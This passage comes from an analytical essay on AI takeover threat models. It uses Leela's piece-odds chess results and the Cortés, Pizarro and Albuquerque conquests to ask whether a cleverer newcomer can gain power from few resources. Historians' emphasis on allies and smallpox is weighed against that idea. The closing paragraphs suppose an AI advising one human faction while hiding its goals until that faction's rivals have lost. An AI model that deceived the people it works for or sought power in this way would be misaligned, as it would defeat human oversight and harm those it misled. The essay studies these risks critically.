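| Queen for a knight | Fast | Jeffery Xiong, a leading grandmaster | Lost 20–14 |
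| Queen | Very fast | Nakamura | Drew the match |

Xiong was the only player to finish ahead in the queen-for-knight challenge, which several other grandmasters also tried. In Jerusalem, Leela started without a rook and played up to 12 games of fast chess at once, running on a home computer. Nobody with a rook's advantage beat it while playing below 97% accuracy, as measured by another chess program.

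Each of these handicaps removes less than half the value of Leela's pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) values the queen at 9 points, each rook at 4.6, the pair of bishops at 7 and each knight at 3, for a total of 31.2 without the pawns. Removing the queen and both bishops takes away 16 points, just over half. At the time, Leela performed at a rating of 2000 to 2700 without its queen, depending on how much time the human had. Each further point of material removed lowers its rating by about 70, so removing the bishops as well would lower it by 490, to roughly 1500 to 2200.

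Lichess starts new players at 1500. By this estimate, a mediocre player would be about evenly matched against Leela with half its army in slower games and would lose nearly every fast one. Kaufman suggests in *LeelaPieceOdds* (2024) that players below 1500 may need Leela to give up its queen and both rooks, which is 58% of the total, though he had almost no data on handicaps that large. According to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, the game records probably overstate Leela's strength, partly because people who start winning move on to a harder setting. In the discussion below it, someone who had played perhaps 15 normal games ever describes beating Leela on the ninth attempt, when it had no bishops or knights.

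The claim about half the pieces is therefore too confident, though it would have looked safe a few years ago. According to *Search-contempt* (2025), before 2023 even the top programs could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 when the program started with a piece missing. An ordinary chess program plans for an opponent who makes no mistakes, and against such an opponent a side without its queen has no good moves. Leela's developers trained it against a model of how people play, so it looks for positions in which people go wrong. Older versions got worse if they searched too far ahead, because they began to play like ordinary programs. Much of the advantage came from having the right model of the target, as it did for the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained.

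More time to think greatly reduces that advantage. At rook odds, Leela performed about 600 rating points better in fast games than in slow ones. A person who can sleep on a decision is in a situation similar to the slow game.

Chess may also mislead because its rules protect the stronger player. The human has to answer every move and isn't allowed to get help. If allowed to use an ordinary chess program on a phone, even a beginner who starts a rook ahead should beat Leela easily. Leela can also play again after it loses. Its odds versions had played more than a million games by December 2025, whereas a system that bungled an attempt to recruit someone might not get another chance. And winning at chess doesn't require the loser to do anything for the winner, as controlling someone does.

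In other ways the real world may favour skill more than chess does. The near-beginner noticed that with only a few pieces left, Leela had so few possible moves that a human could check each one. Outside chess, the side that starts with fewer resources can look for moves that nobody thought to check, and it can acquire more resources.

### Cortés and his allies

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the effects of AI, looked to history for people who gained leverage they had lacked. His *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, published by AI Impacts, describes three small forces that won control of huge regions in the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and defeated the Aztec empire in two years. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand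 men, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

The Europeans had better technology than their enemies, but Kokotajlo thinks the gap was too small to explain the results. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have taken Mexico. He thinks the Europeans also had more diplomatic and strategic cunning from experience of earlier conquests. If so, an AI with a modest advantage in technology and cunning might take over from a very small start.

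Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, calls such a takeover a diplomatic process. The newcomer defeats or wins over one group, uses its soldiers against the next, and grows with each victory. By the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native allies.

Historians put much more weight on those allies. The archaeologist David Carballo argues in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without them, above all the people of Tlaxcala, who had held out against the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcalans first fought the Spaniards, then joined them, bringing tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food and a safe place to retreat. According to a summary of the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, native people saw the war as a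 civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. ICT, a news outlet that covers Indigenous peoples, reports that Restall also rejects the idea that the Aztecs lost to superior cunning and attributes their defeat to disease, local rivalries and Spanish steel.

Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 with an expedition that the governor of Cuba had sent to replace Cortés. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* estimates that it killed five to eight million people within six months, including the Aztec ruler Cuitláhuac. *Emergence of epidemic diseases* calls the outbreak the pivotal factor in Cortés's victory. The Spaniards were mostly immune, an advantage they had neither planned nor understood.

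In a comment on the AI Impacts article, Matthew Barnett adds that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century. Many African states had technology no better than the Aztecs', but their people were immune to the same diseases as Europeans. Kokotajlo conceded that his argument might hold only in times of chaos, then withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. He can point out that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies and that plague played no part in Afonso's success. But Afonso's case, the only one without an epidemic, is also the least like a takeover, because he took ports and left the great Asian empires standing.

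There is no reason to think that the Spaniards or Portuguese were more intelligent than their opponents in any of the three cases. The cases count against the view that a newcomer must begin with great resources. They are weaker evidence that cleverness can produce those resources anywhere, because Cortés arrived in a country where many people already wanted to fight the Aztecs. These included the Tlaxcalans, who may have thought, with some justification, that they were using him.

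They misjudged what would come afterwards. Carballo explains that native empires usually taxed the cities they defeated and let them run their own affairs, whereas Spain meant to rule directly. The Tlaxcalans negotiated some self-government for the rest of the century, but the Spaniards broke treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might begin similarly, as a conflict between groups of people, one of which has AI advisers. That group might have good reasons to accept the help, and might not discover the advisers' goals until its rivals had lost.
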